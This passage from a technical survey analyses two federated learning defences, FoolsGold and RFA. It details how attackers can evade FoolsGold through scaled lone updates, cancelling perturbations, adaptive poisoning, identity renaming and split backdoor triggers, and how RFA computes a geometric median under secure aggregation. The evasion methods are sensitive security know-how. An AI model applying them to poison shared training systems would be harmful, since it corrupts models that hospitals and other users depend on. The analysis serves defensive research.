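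Small batches, which scatter the sybils' updates, also did little to help the sybils. The attack success rate stayed close to 0 for batch sizes from 1 to 100, except on Amazon with a batch size of 1, where it reached 4.76%. Fung and colleagues attribute this to Amazon's 10,000 input features, which leave a lot of room for two updates to differ. These sybils did not use the much more effective strategy of altering their updates after training to look different from one another.

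### When honest clients have similar data

FoolsGold depends on honest clients differing from one another, so Fung and colleagues varied how much the clients' data overlapped. They drew 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each honest client's data evenly from all the classes and the rest from a single class. They built the datasets of five sybils in the same way, then changed every label of 0 to 1. When all the data were drawn evenly, about 10% of each sybil's data were therefore poisoned.

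They tested all 25 combinations on MNIST and VGGFace2. On MNIST, the attack success rate was always 0.2% or 0.3%. The paper reports a maximum below 1% for both datasets, but its grid of results includes one VGGFace2 value of 1.2%. FoolsGold could still tell honest clients from sybils because random batches kept the honest updates from being too similar, while the false labels pushed all the sybils' updates in the same direction.

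The grid lists only attack success, so readers can't tell from it whether FoolsGold also discarded honest updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that evaluations should also report lost accuracy and how stable an attack is over time.

One test in the first version of Fung and colleagues' preprint did measure accuracy. Each client held data from its own class and from a growing number of the other classes, up to all of them. Accuracy fell on MNIST, Amazon and KDDCup99 as the overlap grew, because honest clients with a class in common began to look like sybils. When every client had data from every class, the MNIST and Amazon models did well, but the KDDCup99 model did very badly. KDDCup99 results were erratic throughout, and the attack succeeded at overlaps of 60% and 80%. Fung and colleagues suspect that KDDCup99's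 41 input features leave too little room for honest updates to differ.

Later versions of the paper replace this test with the grid, which leaves out KDDCup99. There is therefore good evidence that FoolsGold stops the attack on MNIST and VGGFace2 when clients' data overlap, but much weaker evidence that it keeps honest clients' contributions.

### Removing one step at a time

Fung and colleagues also measured how much the history, pardoning and the logit step each contribute, by removing each one under an attack that should make it necessary. In each pair of numbers in this table, the first is for the full method and the second is for the method without that component. The target class is the one the attacker wants the model to choose.

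| Step removed | Attack | Attack success | Overall error | Error on target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 sybils, MNIST | 0.26% → 35.3% | 13.6% → 17.8% | 13.2% → 12.3% |
| Pardoning | 5 intrusions labelled normal, KDDCup99 | 0.57% → 0% | 4.10% → 19.8% | 19.7% → 99.9% |
| Logit | 990 sybils, MNIST | 0.18% → 92.9% | 15.6% → 47.3% | 17.1% → 19.1% |

In the history test, the sybils used batches of one image and 80% of their data was poisoned, so their updates in any one round varied a lot. Comparing only the current round's updates was no longer enough to catch them. Most of the main results come from runs without the history, so they show only that FoolsGold can catch sybils from a single round when the sybils' updates are very alike.

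Without pardoning, no attack got through, but the model misclassified almost all normal traffic because FoolsGold treated the honest client that held that traffic as one of the sybils. Normal traffic makes up about 20% of the data, so this mistake accounts for nearly all of the rise in overall error. Measuring only attack success would hide this error and make FoolsGold look better without pardoning.

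Without the logit step, overall error rose by about 32 percentage points. Only about a tenth of the digits are 1s, so the sybils must have worsened the model's predictions for other digits too.

Fung and colleagues tested each step on one dataset and one attack chosen for it. Each step clearly helped in its test, but the results don't show how much it contributes elsewhere.

### Small tests with every client present

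MNIST and label flipping are both easy tests for a defence. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) examined 50 papers on federated learning defences and found that about 30% used only MNIST, which they consider naturally resistant to poisoning, and about 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping. Fung and colleagues also used three other datasets, but they ran the overlap grid on only two, and the 990-sybil attack and two of the three ablations only on MNIST. Their backdoor was also easy to spot, because all the sybils' images had the same trigger and label.

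The number of clients is a larger problem. According to Khan and colleagues, systems in which every client takes part in every round are usually cross-silo, with up to about 100 clients. Fung and colleagues' tests are about that size. But a group of hospitals, for example, generally knows who its members are, so an attacker would find it hard to add five fake ones. Sybils are more plausible in open cross-device systems, where only a small sample of the clients takes part in each round.

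Chen and colleagues criticise research that puts a fixed number of attackers in every round, because doing so makes attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control 71 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of them into a round.

But fixed participation also makes FoolsGold look stronger, because the sybils always appear together. Suppose an attacker controls 5 of the 100 clients. The server picks none of them in 58% of rounds, exactly one in 34%, and two or more in 8%. A server that compares only the current round's updates would therefore face a lone attacker, FoolsGold's hardest case, in about four out of five rounds that include any sybils. Keeping a history could help if the server also compared each client with the records of absent ones, but Fung and colleagues' experiments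 can't show how well this would work, because no client was ever absent.

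## How attackers get past FoolsGold

FoolsGold treats closely matching updates from two clients as evidence that one attacker controls both. An attacker can get past it by avoiding such matches, most simply by using only one client.

### A lone attacker has no match

A lone attacker can scale up its update without being detected, because cosine similarity ignores length and no other step in FoolsGold limits the size of an update. FoolsGold does even worse than plain averaging on the four vectors used earlier to show the weakness of averaging. Three honest clients send (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and the attacker sends (−46, 14). The attacker's similarity to every honest client is negative, which FoolsGold treats as 0. Each honest update has a similarity of 0.95 to its closest match, because all three point in roughly the same direction. The provisional weights are therefore 1 for the attacker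 and 0.05 for each honest client, and the logit step turns 0.05 into 0. FoolsGold discards the three honest updates and adds (−46, 14) to the model, whereas plain averaging would add only (−10, 5).

This example is extreme because two parameters leave honest updates very little room to differ, but the same thing has happened with real networks. In an experiment in *More is Better (Mostly)*, five clients, one of them malicious, trained models to classify graphs. FoolsGold gave the malicious client a weight of 1 and the four honest clients a weight of 0. With one type of network, GraphSage, the attack success rate rose by about 20% and accuracy on clean data fell by more than 20%.

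When FoolsGold gives the honest clients a weight of 0, model replacement is easier than under federated averaging. FoolsGold's published formula doesn't divide the sum of the updates, so an attacker can replace the shared model by sending the unscaled difference between its own model and the shared one. If the operator does divide the sum, the attacker can scale up its update as before.

A lone attacker does less damage when the honest clients' data differ enough for those clients to keep their weight. In the MNIST test, for example, a lone attacker had a success rate of 23%. Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold against an attack by five sybils and a simultaneous model-replacement attack by another client. FoolsGold stopped the sybils but missed the other client, so the researchers recommend running it together with Multi-Krum.

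The gap may extend to small groups. According to *XFED* (2026), which studies malicious clients that don't communicate with one another, FoolsGold did poorly against a few attackers on MNIST, improved as their number grew, and got worse again when they made up a large share of the clients. Its performance also varied widely between datasets. Some of the attacks tested were untargeted, which FoolsGold was not designed to stop, so the results are stronger evidence that its protection is inconsistent than that it fails against the attacks it was designed for.

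### Perturbations that cancel out

An attacker with several sybils can make their updates look unrelated by adding perturbations that cancel when the server sums the updates. If two sybils both want to move the model by (3, 0), and the second parameter has no effect on the model's answers, they can send (3, 3) and (3, −3). These vectors are at right angles, so FoolsGold gives both sybils full weight. Each update is only 1.41 times as long as the original, so a limit on length might not catch it.

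Keeping a history doesn't solve this problem, because a perturbation that stays the same in every round, unlike the scatter from small training batches, builds up as fast as the poison. After 100 rounds, the two sybils' histories are (300, 300) and (300, −300), which are still at right angles.

For larger groups, Fung and colleagues describe using several perturbations at right angles to one another, each paired with its negative. This disguise is weaker than for a single pair, because all the sybils share the poisoned part of the update. If the poisoned part and every perturbation have the same length, two sybils from different pairs have a similarity of 0.5, which is enough to lower their weights when honest clients differ strongly. A larger group therefore needs longer perturbations, which make its updates easier to spot by length.

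Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold's countermeasure, which compares only the parameters that matter to the model's predictions, on their one-layer MNIST model. They ranked the parameters by size and varied the share that FoolsGold compared, from the top 0.1% (about eight parameters) to all of them. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all the parameters, but its success rate was close to 0 once the share fell below 10%. At 1%, the model's overall accuracy began to fall, because honest clients also look alike when the server compares so few parameters. A softer version, which keeps all the parameters but weights each by its size, did about as well as the best cut-off, and the operator doesn't have to find the range in which a cut-off works.

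MNIST suits this filter unusually well. Each parameter in the one-layer model multiplies one pixel, and much of every image is black background, where pixels have a value of 0. A parameter that multiplies 0 can't affect the answer, so an attacker can change it freely, but the filter can also easily ignore it.

The filter is harder to justify in a deep network. In Fung and colleagues' preprint, the argument that a parameter's size measures its influence depends on the inputs being normalised, or put on a common scale. But a deep network's output layer receives features computed by earlier layers, which can differ in scale and change during training. A small parameter that multiplies a large feature may then matter more than a large parameter that multiplies a feature close to 0.

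The earlier layers are a bigger problem, because FoolsGold leaves them out of the comparison. Perturbing them wouldn't help sybils look different, but the server doesn't check them for poison either. Sybils that made most of their harmful changes there would only have to disguise the small part of the update that belongs to the output layer. Fung and colleagues tested perturbation only on MNIST, so their test can't show how well the countermeasure works in a deep network.

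In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested a version of FoolsGold that had the history, pardoning and logit step but lacked the importance-weight filter. They trained a small network to predict which patients would die in hospital, divided 546,028 admissions among ten simulated hospitals, and let sybils join in round 10. FoolsGold stopped sybils that all sent the same random vector. In another experiment, each sybil added its own noise to the shared vector. At the strongest noise level, which lowered the sybils' expected similarity to 0.5, FoolsGold reduced the weights of honest hospitals instead, and five sybils held all the weight by round 26. The hospitals were all learning the same two-way prediction, so their updates were probably more alike than those of the noisy sybils.

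Fung and colleagues argue that disguising sybils makes an attack less effective, because updates that differ more are less focused on the attacker's goal. This is true of targeted poisoning if the disguise affects parameters that matter. But in the attack on the hospitals, the attacker only wanted to damage the model, and a random vector does about as much harm with noise added because it is still random.

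### Poisoning only when the similarity is low

An attacker knows everything its own sybils have sent, so it can calculate their similarity as the server does. If the server uses importance weights, the attacker can calculate these too, because they come from the shared model that every client receives. The attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update.

Fung and colleagues based an attack on this idea. Before each round, every sybil compares its history with those of the other sybils. If its highest similarity is above a chosen limit, M, it sends a perturbation that contains no poison. Otherwise it sends a poisoned update. A low limit makes the sybils harder to detect, but they send poisoned updates less often.

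They measured this trade-off with two sybils on MNIST, using the softer importance weights that had worked best against cancelling perturbations. When the limit M was above 0.27, FoolsGold detected and removed the poisoning. With a lower limit the poisoning got through, but the attacker needed more sybils to make up for the rounds in which they didn't poison. If sybils poison one round in four, the attacker needs four of them to match the influence of one honest client whose data contradict the attack. With M at 0.01, the attacker needs at least ten sybils for each such client, whereas under plain averaging it only needs more sybils than there are such clients.

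The limit of 0.27 is lower than the similarity of about 0.38 at which FoolsGold's formulas normally begin to reduce a client's weight. This may be partly because the sybils check their similarity before sending a poisoned update, which then raises it. Fung and colleagues note that the right limit depends on the number of honest clients, the data they hold and the share of parameters that the server compares. An attacker doesn't know all of these. If it sets the limit too high, FoolsGold detects the sybils, and if it creates too few accounts, honest clients outweigh them.

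Ten sybils per opposing client isn't many for the kind of attacker that FoolsGold is supposed to stop. In the basic MNIST set-up, only one honest client has any 1s, so ten sybils might be enough to change how the model classifies them. Fung and colleagues' largest test pitted 990 sybils against 10 honest clients, or 99 for each. However, they calculated the number of sybils needed from how often just two could send poisoned updates. In a group of ten, each sybil has to stay unlike nine others, which may force it to poison less often, so the number needed could be higher.

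Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough sybils and a low enough limit can defeat FoolsGold on the datasets they studied. In their preprint, they suggest making the defence less predictable, for example by comparing a random subset of each client's parameters or a random part of its history. The attacker could then no longer reproduce the server's calculation exactly. Fung and colleagues didn't test this idea.

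Attackers can also switch between good and bad behaviour without calculating anything. In *Attacks against Federated Learning Defense Systems and their Mitigation*, Lewis, Varadharajan and Noman (2023) call these on-off attacks and report that they got past several well-known defences. Clients can alternate honest training with label flipping, or with free riding, which means receiving the shared model without contributing to it.

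FoolsGold's history is a plain sum that weights old updates as heavily as new ones, so sybils can hide poisoned updates by sending honest ones first. Suppose two sybils each send 100 honest updates, based on different data, and then start to send the same poisoned update. Assume that all the updates have the same length, that each sybil's honest updates point in one direction, and that the two honest directions and the poisoned one are at right angles to each other. After ten poisoned rounds, the similarity of the two histories is 10²/(100² + 10²), or about 0.01. It takes 79 poisoned rounds to pass 0.38. Comparing only the current round's updates would expose these sybils at once, but it would miss sybils whose updates vary a lot from round to round.

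### Sybils with different data or different goals

Sybils that train on different data may produce different updates even if the attacker does nothing to disguise them. How much the updates differ depends largely on whether the sybils are training the model to give the same wrong answer.

Attackers may not get past FoolsGold just by training on different examples. The KDDCup99 attackers mislabelled five different kinds of network intrusion, but FoolsGold stopped them. They were all raising the score for the same class, so their updates changed many of the same parameters in the same direction.

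Giving sybils different goals separates their updates more effectively. If one sybil wants 1s classified as 7s and another wants 4s classified as 9s, they raise the scores of different classes. Their updates therefore overlap little in a one-layer model, and FoolsGold treats them almost like two lone attackers. When Fung and colleagues tested several goals at once, each sybil shared its goal with others that sent nearly identical updates. They didn't test a group in which every sybil had a different goal.

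The attacker gives up some strength this way, because only one client works towards each goal. The attacker can avoid much of that loss by splitting a backdoor trigger into pieces and giving each sybil a different one. Fung and colleagues list this method among the attacks FoolsGold doesn't handle well. In *More is Better (Mostly)*, two sybils that used different pieces both got a weight of 1, while the three honest clients averaged about 0.8. FoolsGold also missed a split trigger on non-IID CIFAR-10 photographs in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025). In that paper, it did somewhat better against an attack that confines the malicious updates to the same few parameters, because that makes the updates more alike.

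### Clients with little history

A sybil can also discard its history by leaving and rejoining under a new name. In the simplified example used earlier to explain the history, the similarity of two sybils' histories after T rounds is T/(T + 4), which is 0.33 after two rounds, 0.43 after three and 0.64 after seven. If the honest clients are very different from one another, the sybils keep their full weight for two rounds, start to lose it in the third and have none left by the seventh, so they could avoid losing any by changing their names every two rounds.

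Frequent renaming should have much the same effect as removing FoolsGold's history. It helps sybils whose individual updates vary a lot, such as those with batches of one image, which FoolsGold could stop on MNIST only with the history. Sybils whose updates are already very alike within a single round gain nothing from it. FoolsGold used no history in most of Fung and colleagues' successful tests, so renaming would have made no difference in them.

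The server can't just distrust newcomers, because new phones join all the time and giving them little weight would exclude honest people's data as well. Such a rule would also reward sybils that behave well for a while before they attack. Fung and colleagues recognise that long-lived sybils could use their stability to build a reputation with the server.

Dao and colleagues recommend a large pool of clients and a low selection rate to limit how often malicious updates get in. But each client, honest or malicious, then submits too few updates for FoolsGold to build the history it needs, and a round often includes only one sybil.

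An operator could keep every absent client's record, but with ten million phones and 5,000 output-layer numbers for each, the histories would fill about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies this storage, and the comparison of every pair of clients, as limits on how far FoolsGold can scale. If the server saves space by deleting the records of clients it hasn't seen for some time, a sybil can stay away until its record is deleted and then return with no history.

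### When honest clients look like sybils

FoolsGold can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Suppose two of five hospitals treat similar patients, so their updates have a similarity of 0.90, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.20. The two similar hospitals get a provisional weight of 0.10 and the others get 0.80. After the division and the logit step, these weights become 0 and 1. If the two similar hospitals are the only ones that treat a certain disease, the shared model learns nothing about it, even though it could have learned from either hospital if the other had not taken part.

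Under federated averaging, a pattern has more influence on the model when it appears in many clients' data. FoolsGold can give such a pattern less influence than one found in only one client's data, because it treats similar updates as evidence of collusion.

The number of clients in a round affects this risk. Suppose there are ten equally common types of client, and clients of the same type send similar updates. In a round of ten clients, a given client has a 61% chance of being with at least one other of its type. With 50 clients, the chance is over 99%. One client of a rare type can then make all the others lose their weight, as in the earlier example of ten honest clients. A small round therefore tends to keep sybils from appearing together, while a large round tends to make honest clients look like sybils.

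Independent experiments suggest that FoolsGold's performance depends on how data are distributed among clients, and not always in the way its design would predict. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* reproduced the defence on CIFAR-10 and found it much more resistant to sybils than federated averaging, but noted that honest participants with similar histories cause false positives. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, found that FoolsGold worked well when the clients' CIFAR-10 data were IID and much less well when they were not.

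Jebreel and colleagues' result is surprising because greater differences between honest clients should make sybils easier to pick out. One possible explanation is that non-IID data are rarely divided as neatly as in Fung and colleagues' setup, which gave each client one class. If some clients share their most common classes and others have unusual data, the clients with unusual data get the largest provisional weights and lower everyone else's. With IID data, honest clients tend to be about equally similar to one another, so the division can restore their weights together.

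An attacker could deliberately cause false positives. Lewis and colleagues describe "bad mouthing" attacks, which reduce a chosen client's influence on the shared model. Under FoolsGold, a sybil could in principle do this by resembling the victim. It can't see the victim's update, but it could produce a similar one by training honestly on similar data. For example, if one honest client holds all the 1s, a sybil with its own correctly labelled 1s might become that client's closest match. Pardoning wouldn't protect the victim, because the two clients' maximum similarities would be equal. If the similarity were high enough, both would lose their weight and the model would stop learning to recognise 1s. Inspecting the sybil's update wouldn't expose the attack, because the update would come from honest training.

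### The attacks that FoolsGold was meant to stop

In their 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues claim only that FoolsGold stops targeted poisoning by sybils that train on the same data and stay in the system, so many of these problems fall outside their claim. The paper's conclusion lists cancelling perturbations, adaptive sending and split triggers as attacks that the method doesn't handle well.

This is a fair answer to the criticism that FoolsGold misses a lone attacker or a client that keeps changing its name. It is a weaker answer for coordinated attacks, because Fung and colleagues' threat model allows sybils to coordinate and to send any vector, which is all that cancelling perturbations and adaptive sending require. An attacker who already runs a group of sybils can switch to either method by changing the sybils' software, without access to the server or to any honest client's data.

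## How RFA computes a geometric median of the updates

In RFA, clients train as they do in federated averaging, but the server combines their updates by approximating the geometric median instead of taking the average. The server stores no past updates and doesn't need the number of malicious clients. It doesn't need access to any single client's update either, so RFA can run under secure aggregation.

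### The point with the smallest total distance

The geometric median of the updates Δ₁ to Δₘ is the point v that minimises

g(v) = p₁|v − Δ₁| + p₂|v − Δ₂| + … + pₘ|v − Δₘ|

Here |v − Δᵢ| is the straight-line distance from v to client i's update, and pᵢ is the client's share of the round's training examples. If each update is a single number, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The geometric median is unique unless all the updates lie on one line, which is very unlikely with thousands of parameters.

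Pillutla and colleagues recount that Fermat and Torricelli studied the geometric median problem in the 1600s, and that Weber took it up in 1909 as a question of where to build a facility, such as a warehouse, that serves several places.

The average minimises a similar sum in which every distance is squared, which gives distant updates much more influence. Each client can be thought of as pulling v towards its own update, with a force equal to how fast its term in the sum falls as v moves closer. Without the square, moving v by 0.01 towards an update shortens the distance by 0.01, whether the update is 1 or 1,000 away, so each client pulls with a constant force of pᵢ. With the square, the force grows in proportion to the distance.

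At the geometric median the pulls cancel out. If uᵢ is the vector of length 1 that points from v towards Δᵢ, the balance condition is

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ = 0

This condition applies only when v is not one of the updates, because a point has no direction to itself. A client's update is the geometric median if the other clients' combined pull at that point is no stronger than that client's weight.

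The four equally weighted vectors from the introduction, (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and the attacker's (−46, 14), are an example of this. At (1, 2), the pulls from the other three vectors partly cancel, leaving a combined pull of only 0.63 times one client's weight. The geometric median is therefore (1, 2), an honest client's update, whereas the average is (−10, 5).

### Why distance doesn't help an attacker

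Suppose four honest clients send updates at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an attacker sends (100, 100). All five updates have equal weight. The average of the honest updates is (0.5, 0.5), and including the attacker's update moves the average to (20.4, 20.4).

By symmetry, the geometric median lies on the diagonal, at some point (t, t). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the clients at those two corners pull in opposite directions and cancel out. The attacker pulls up the diagonal with a force of one unit, so the clients at (1, 0) and (0, 1) must together pull down it with the same force. This happens when

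√2(2t − 1) = √(t² + (1 − t)²)

The solution is t = (1 + 1/√3)/2, or about 0.79, so the attacker has moved the geometric median from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.79, 0.79), which is still inside the square. The coordinate-wise median of the same five updates is (1, 1).

If the attacker sends (3, 3) instead, the average falls to (1, 1), but the geometric median doesn't change, because (3, 3) lies in the same direction from it as (100, 100). Even (0.9, 0.9), which is inside the square, gives the same result. Sending a distant update therefore gives the attacker no advantage over sending a nearby one, which is why the more successful attacks on RFA stay close to the honest updates. The attacker can also choose the exact result by sending an update that is closer still. If it sends (0.7, 0.7), the geometric median is (0.7, 0.7), because the honest clients' combined pull there is only 0.74 units.

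The balance of forces also explains why the geometric median has a breakdown point of one half. At a point far from the honest updates, the honest clients all pull in nearly the same direction, back towards their updates. If they hold more than half of the weight, the attackers can't match that pull, so the balance point can't be far from the honest updates. If the attackers hold half or more, they can all send the same vector, and the honest clients can't pull the result away from it.

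The threshold is half of the total weight, which may be quite different from half of the clients. Pillutla and colleagues weight clients by how many examples they hold. In one of their datasets, made up of lines from Shakespeare's plays, each client is a character. The median character has 1,170 training examples and the largest has 70,600. In a round of 50 clients, if the other 49 were all of median size, the largest would hold 55% of the weight and could set the result alone. *FedSECA* (2024), which presents a different defence and compares it with RFA, gives every client the same weight in its version of RFA. This prevents a large client from setting the result alone and removes any gain from exaggerating a dataset's size.

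RFA also limits the influence of honest clients. Suppose nine hospitals send nearly identical updates and a tenth, which treats a rare disease, sends a very different one. The average lies about 10% of the way from the nine similar updates to the different one, but the geometric median stays very close to the nine.

### Finding the point by repeated averaging

There is no general formula for the geometric median, but rearranging the balance condition suggests a way to approximate it:

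v = (β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … + βₘΔₘ) / (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₘ), where βᵢ = pᵢ/|v − Δᵢ|

The geometric median is thus a weighted average of the updates, in which each client's weight is divided by the distance from its update to the median. The server can't compute this average directly, because the weights depend on the median itself. In 1937 the mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published a method that starts with a guess for v, uses it to compute the weights, takes the weighted average, and repeats with that average as the new guess.

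Weiszfeld's method becomes unstable when a guess lands on or very near one of the updates, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Pillutla and colleagues' version, the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm, sets a minimum distance, ν. It works as follows:

1. The server sends its current guess, v, to every client in the round.
2. Each client computes its weight, βᵢ = pᵢ/max(ν, |v − Δᵢ|).
3. The server obtains the weighted average of the updates, which becomes the new guess.
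4. The server and clients repeat steps 1 to 3 a fixed number of times, and the server then adds the last guess to the model.

The clients train only once, before step 1, and their updates stay the same throughout. A pass here means one run through steps 1 to 3, as distinct from a round of training. Pillutla and colleagues used three passes and a ν of 0.000001.

In the example with the square, suppose the first guess is the plain average, (20.4, 20.4). The attacker's update is 112.6 away from it, and the honest updates are 27.4 to 28.9 away. The attacker's weight is therefore about a quarter of an honest client's, and its share of the average drops from 20% to 5.9%. The new guess, (6.36, 6.36), is closer to the honest updates, so the attacker's share falls further in the next pass.

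| Pass | Guess before (each coordinate) | Attacker's share | Share of client at (1, 1) | Guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 5.9% | 24% | 6.36 |
| 2 | 6.36 | 1.5% | 27% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.4% | 36% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03% | 88% | 0.96 |

Three passes remove nearly all of the attacker's effect. Progress then slows sharply because the guess is now close to (1, 1), and the client there gets most of the weight in the next average. After ten passes the guess is 0.86, still above the exact answer of 0.79. For a defence, this remaining error matters far less than the drop from 20.4 to 0.97.

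### Why each pass improves the guess

Pillutla and colleagues explain the algorithm by introducing an extra number, ηᵢ, for each client and minimising

G(v, η) = ½ Σ pᵢ(|v − Δᵢ|²/ηᵢ + ηᵢ)

If v is fixed, each client's term is smallest when ηᵢ equals the distance |v − Δᵢ|, and G then equals g(v), the total distance. If the ηᵢ are fixed, G is a sum of squared distances, which is smallest when v is the weighted average of the Δᵢ with weights pᵢ/ηᵢ. Steps 2 and 3 of the algorithm carry out these two minimisations in turn, so G can't increase.

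The minimum distance ν changes the problem slightly, because ηᵢ can't go below it. A client's update that is closer to v than ν pulls with a force proportional to its distance, as in an ordinary average, and one further away pulls with constant force. With a very small ν, the result is practically the geometric median. If ν is larger than the distance between any two updates, the result is their average.

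Pillutla and colleagues also prove a limit on the error after R passes. If v₀ is the first guess, v* is the exact geometric median, and d is the shortest distance from any guess to any update, counted as at least ν, then

g(v) − g(v*) ≤ 2|v₀ − v*|²/(dR) + ν/2

The proof requires the first guess to lie within the region that the updates span, as their average does. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/R, but the guarantee can be very weak after a few passes. In the example, g starts 16.4 above its minimum and is 0.01 above it after three passes, but the formula guarantees only that the gap is below about 345. The choice of three passes therefore rests on experiments, in which Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five were enough for a good approximation. They also cite earlier work showing that Weiszfeld's method converges much faster near the answer, and they saw the same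 in their own tests.

### Keeping the updates hidden

RFA computes the geometric median over several passes because it uses secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server and can efficiently compute only sums and weighted averages. If the server could see the updates, it could compute the median by itself, and the clients would only have to send their updates once.

No weighted average with fixed weights can resist even a single attacker, so a robust rule has to be non-linear. Cryptographic methods can compute non-linear formulas on hidden data, but they need far more communication than secure averaging. For m clients and d parameters, sending the updates takes communication proportional to md. Secure averaging adds a term proportional to m log m, which doesn't depend on the size of the model. For general non-linear formulas, the added term is proportional to md log m.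 Pillutla and colleagues conclude that existing techniques can provide any two of robustness, privacy and low communication, but not all three.

RFA breaks the non-linear calculation of the geometric median into a few weighted averages, which secure aggregation can compute, but this requires more communication. In each pass, a client receives the current estimate of the median and uses it with its own update to compute a weight, without seeing the other clients' updates. The client multiplies its update by the weight and sends both the product and the weight behind random masks. The masks cancel when the server adds up what the clients send, and the server divides the sum of the products by the sum of the weights to get the next estimate.

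In the first pass of the example, the products add up to (0.960, 0.960) and the weights add up to 0.151, leaving out the factor of 1/5 that all the clients share. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (6.36, 6.36). None of this reveals to the server which client sent (100, 100).

Neither FoolsGold nor Krum can run this way, because a client can't compute its own weight or score without seeing other clients' updates.

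### What the server can still learn

Secure aggregation hides individual updates only if no client dominates the average. If one client has 99% of the weight, the average is almost the same as that client's update. Pillutla and colleagues address this in the later version of their paper with a limit on a client's share, for the case in which all clients have the same number of examples:

share ≤ B/(B + (m − 1)d)

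B is the largest distance between any two updates, and d is again the shortest distance from a guess to an update, or ν if that distance is smaller than ν.

The protection this gives depends on how the updates are arranged. Suppose 100 clients each send an update made up of a shared part and their own random part, and the random parts are equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any two updates are then about 1.41 times as far from each other as each is from the centre. When the guess is at the centre, the formula therefore limits every client's share to about 1.4%, not much more than the 1% each would have in a plain average.

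The limit is of little use if a guess lands close to an update. In the example with the square, the client at (1, 1) has 88% of the weight in the fourth pass, so the server would receive something close to that client's update. Such a coincidence is likely with two dimensions and five clients. It is much rarer in large models with many clients, but the theorem doesn't rule it out, because the limit it guarantees can be almost 100% when ν is 0.000001.

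The server also receives several averages of the same updates, whereas in federated averaging it receives only one. The privacy guarantee covers a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages, which is a weaker threat than a server that breaks the protocol.

### Clients that lie during aggregation

Hiding the updates prevents the server from checking the weights that clients compute for themselves, because it sees only sums. A malicious client at (100, 100) could report the weight of a client very close to the guess. It could also send a different vector in each pass.

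Either form of cheating removes RFA's protection. The last pass is an ordinary weighted average, and a client that can choose both its weight and its vector can move this average anywhere, just as it could in federated averaging. Pillutla and colleagues therefore assume that every client, including the malicious ones, computes its weight correctly and keeps its update fixed between passes. They note that any method consisting only of such weighted averages needs this assumption.

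This restriction is reasonable for faulty sensors and for poisoned data on devices whose software is intact, but it is strange for an attacker that has already tampered with its training software. If an attacker fully controls a device, the operator would need to enforce the procedure, for example with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor where the device's owner can't alter the code. The server could close the loophole by collecting the updates openly and running the algorithm itself, but the clients would then lose the privacy that RFA was designed to preserve.

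### The cost in communication

In each pass, the server sends a vector as large as the model to every client, and every client sends one back. Three passes therefore take about three times as much communication as federated averaging. The image classifier described earlier has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, a client would upload about 20 megabytes per training round instead of 6.7, not counting the overhead of the cryptography. Clients do little extra computation, because each measures only one distance per pass.

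The starting point affects how many secure averages the server needs. Computing the plain average as a starting point takes one secure average, so a server limited to three in total would stop at 2.05 in the example instead of 0.97. The server can avoid this extra average by starting from the current model, which corresponds to an update of zero. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (2021) does this.

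That paper also describes the repeated communication as a serious burden and proposes a way to reduce it on wireless networks. Radio signals that arrive at the same time add together, so if all the clients transmit their weighted updates at once, the receiver gets the sum directly. This suits RFA because every pass of the Weiszfeld algorithm computes a weighted average.

### One pass instead of three

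Pillutla and colleagues propose one-step RFA for networks that can't support several passes. It starts from an update of zero and stops after a single pass, so it uses no more secure averages than federated averaging. They describe it as a heuristic, and in their tests it kept most of the full version's robustness.

When the guess is zero, a client's distance from it is just the length of its update, so each client's weight is pᵢ/|Δᵢ|. Ignoring the minimum ν, the result is

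v = (Σ pᵢΔᵢ/|Δᵢ|) / (Σ pᵢ/|Δᵢ|)

The upper sum scales every update to length 1 before weighting it, so a longer update has no more influence on the direction of the result than a shorter one. Dividing by the lower sum multiplies the result by the harmonic mean of the lengths, an average that depends mostly on the smallest values. For the four vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (−46, 14), one pass gives (0.95, 2.03), close to their geometric median of (1, 2).

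The harmonic mean makes one-step RFA sensitive to very short updates. If the attacker sends (0.01, 0) instead of (−46, 14), the result is (0.03, 0.02), and the model barely changes. The exact geometric median would be about (1.50, 1.50). An attacker can't use this to plant a backdoor, but could greatly slow training by sending updates close to zero.

Adding more passes helps only slowly if they also start from zero. After three passes, the result in this example is still only (0.17, 0.16), because the guess starts so close to the attacker's update and moves away slowly. Starting from the plain average, about (1.50, 1.50), would avoid the delay here. The plain average is a poor starting point when the attacker's update is very long, but the first few passes correct that error much faster.

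### Letting clients keep part of the model

The second variant, personalised RFA, deals with honest clients whose data differ. Each client has private parameters, uᵢ, in addition to the shared parameters, w. The client makes predictions with the sum w + uᵢ and never sends uᵢ to the server.

Each client the server selects first trains its private parameters while keeping the shared ones fixed. It then keeps the new private parameters fixed and trains the shared ones. It sends only the change to the shared parameters to the server, which combines the clients' changes with the same geometric median as before.

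In a handwriting model, for example, the private parameters can adapt to one person's way of writing a 7, and the shared ones can capture what most people's 7s have in common. The clients' updates to the shared model then differ less, so the geometric median is less likely to treat honest differences as corruption. Pillutla and colleagues also present designs that share some layers of the network and keep others on the device, instead of adding two sets of parameters together.

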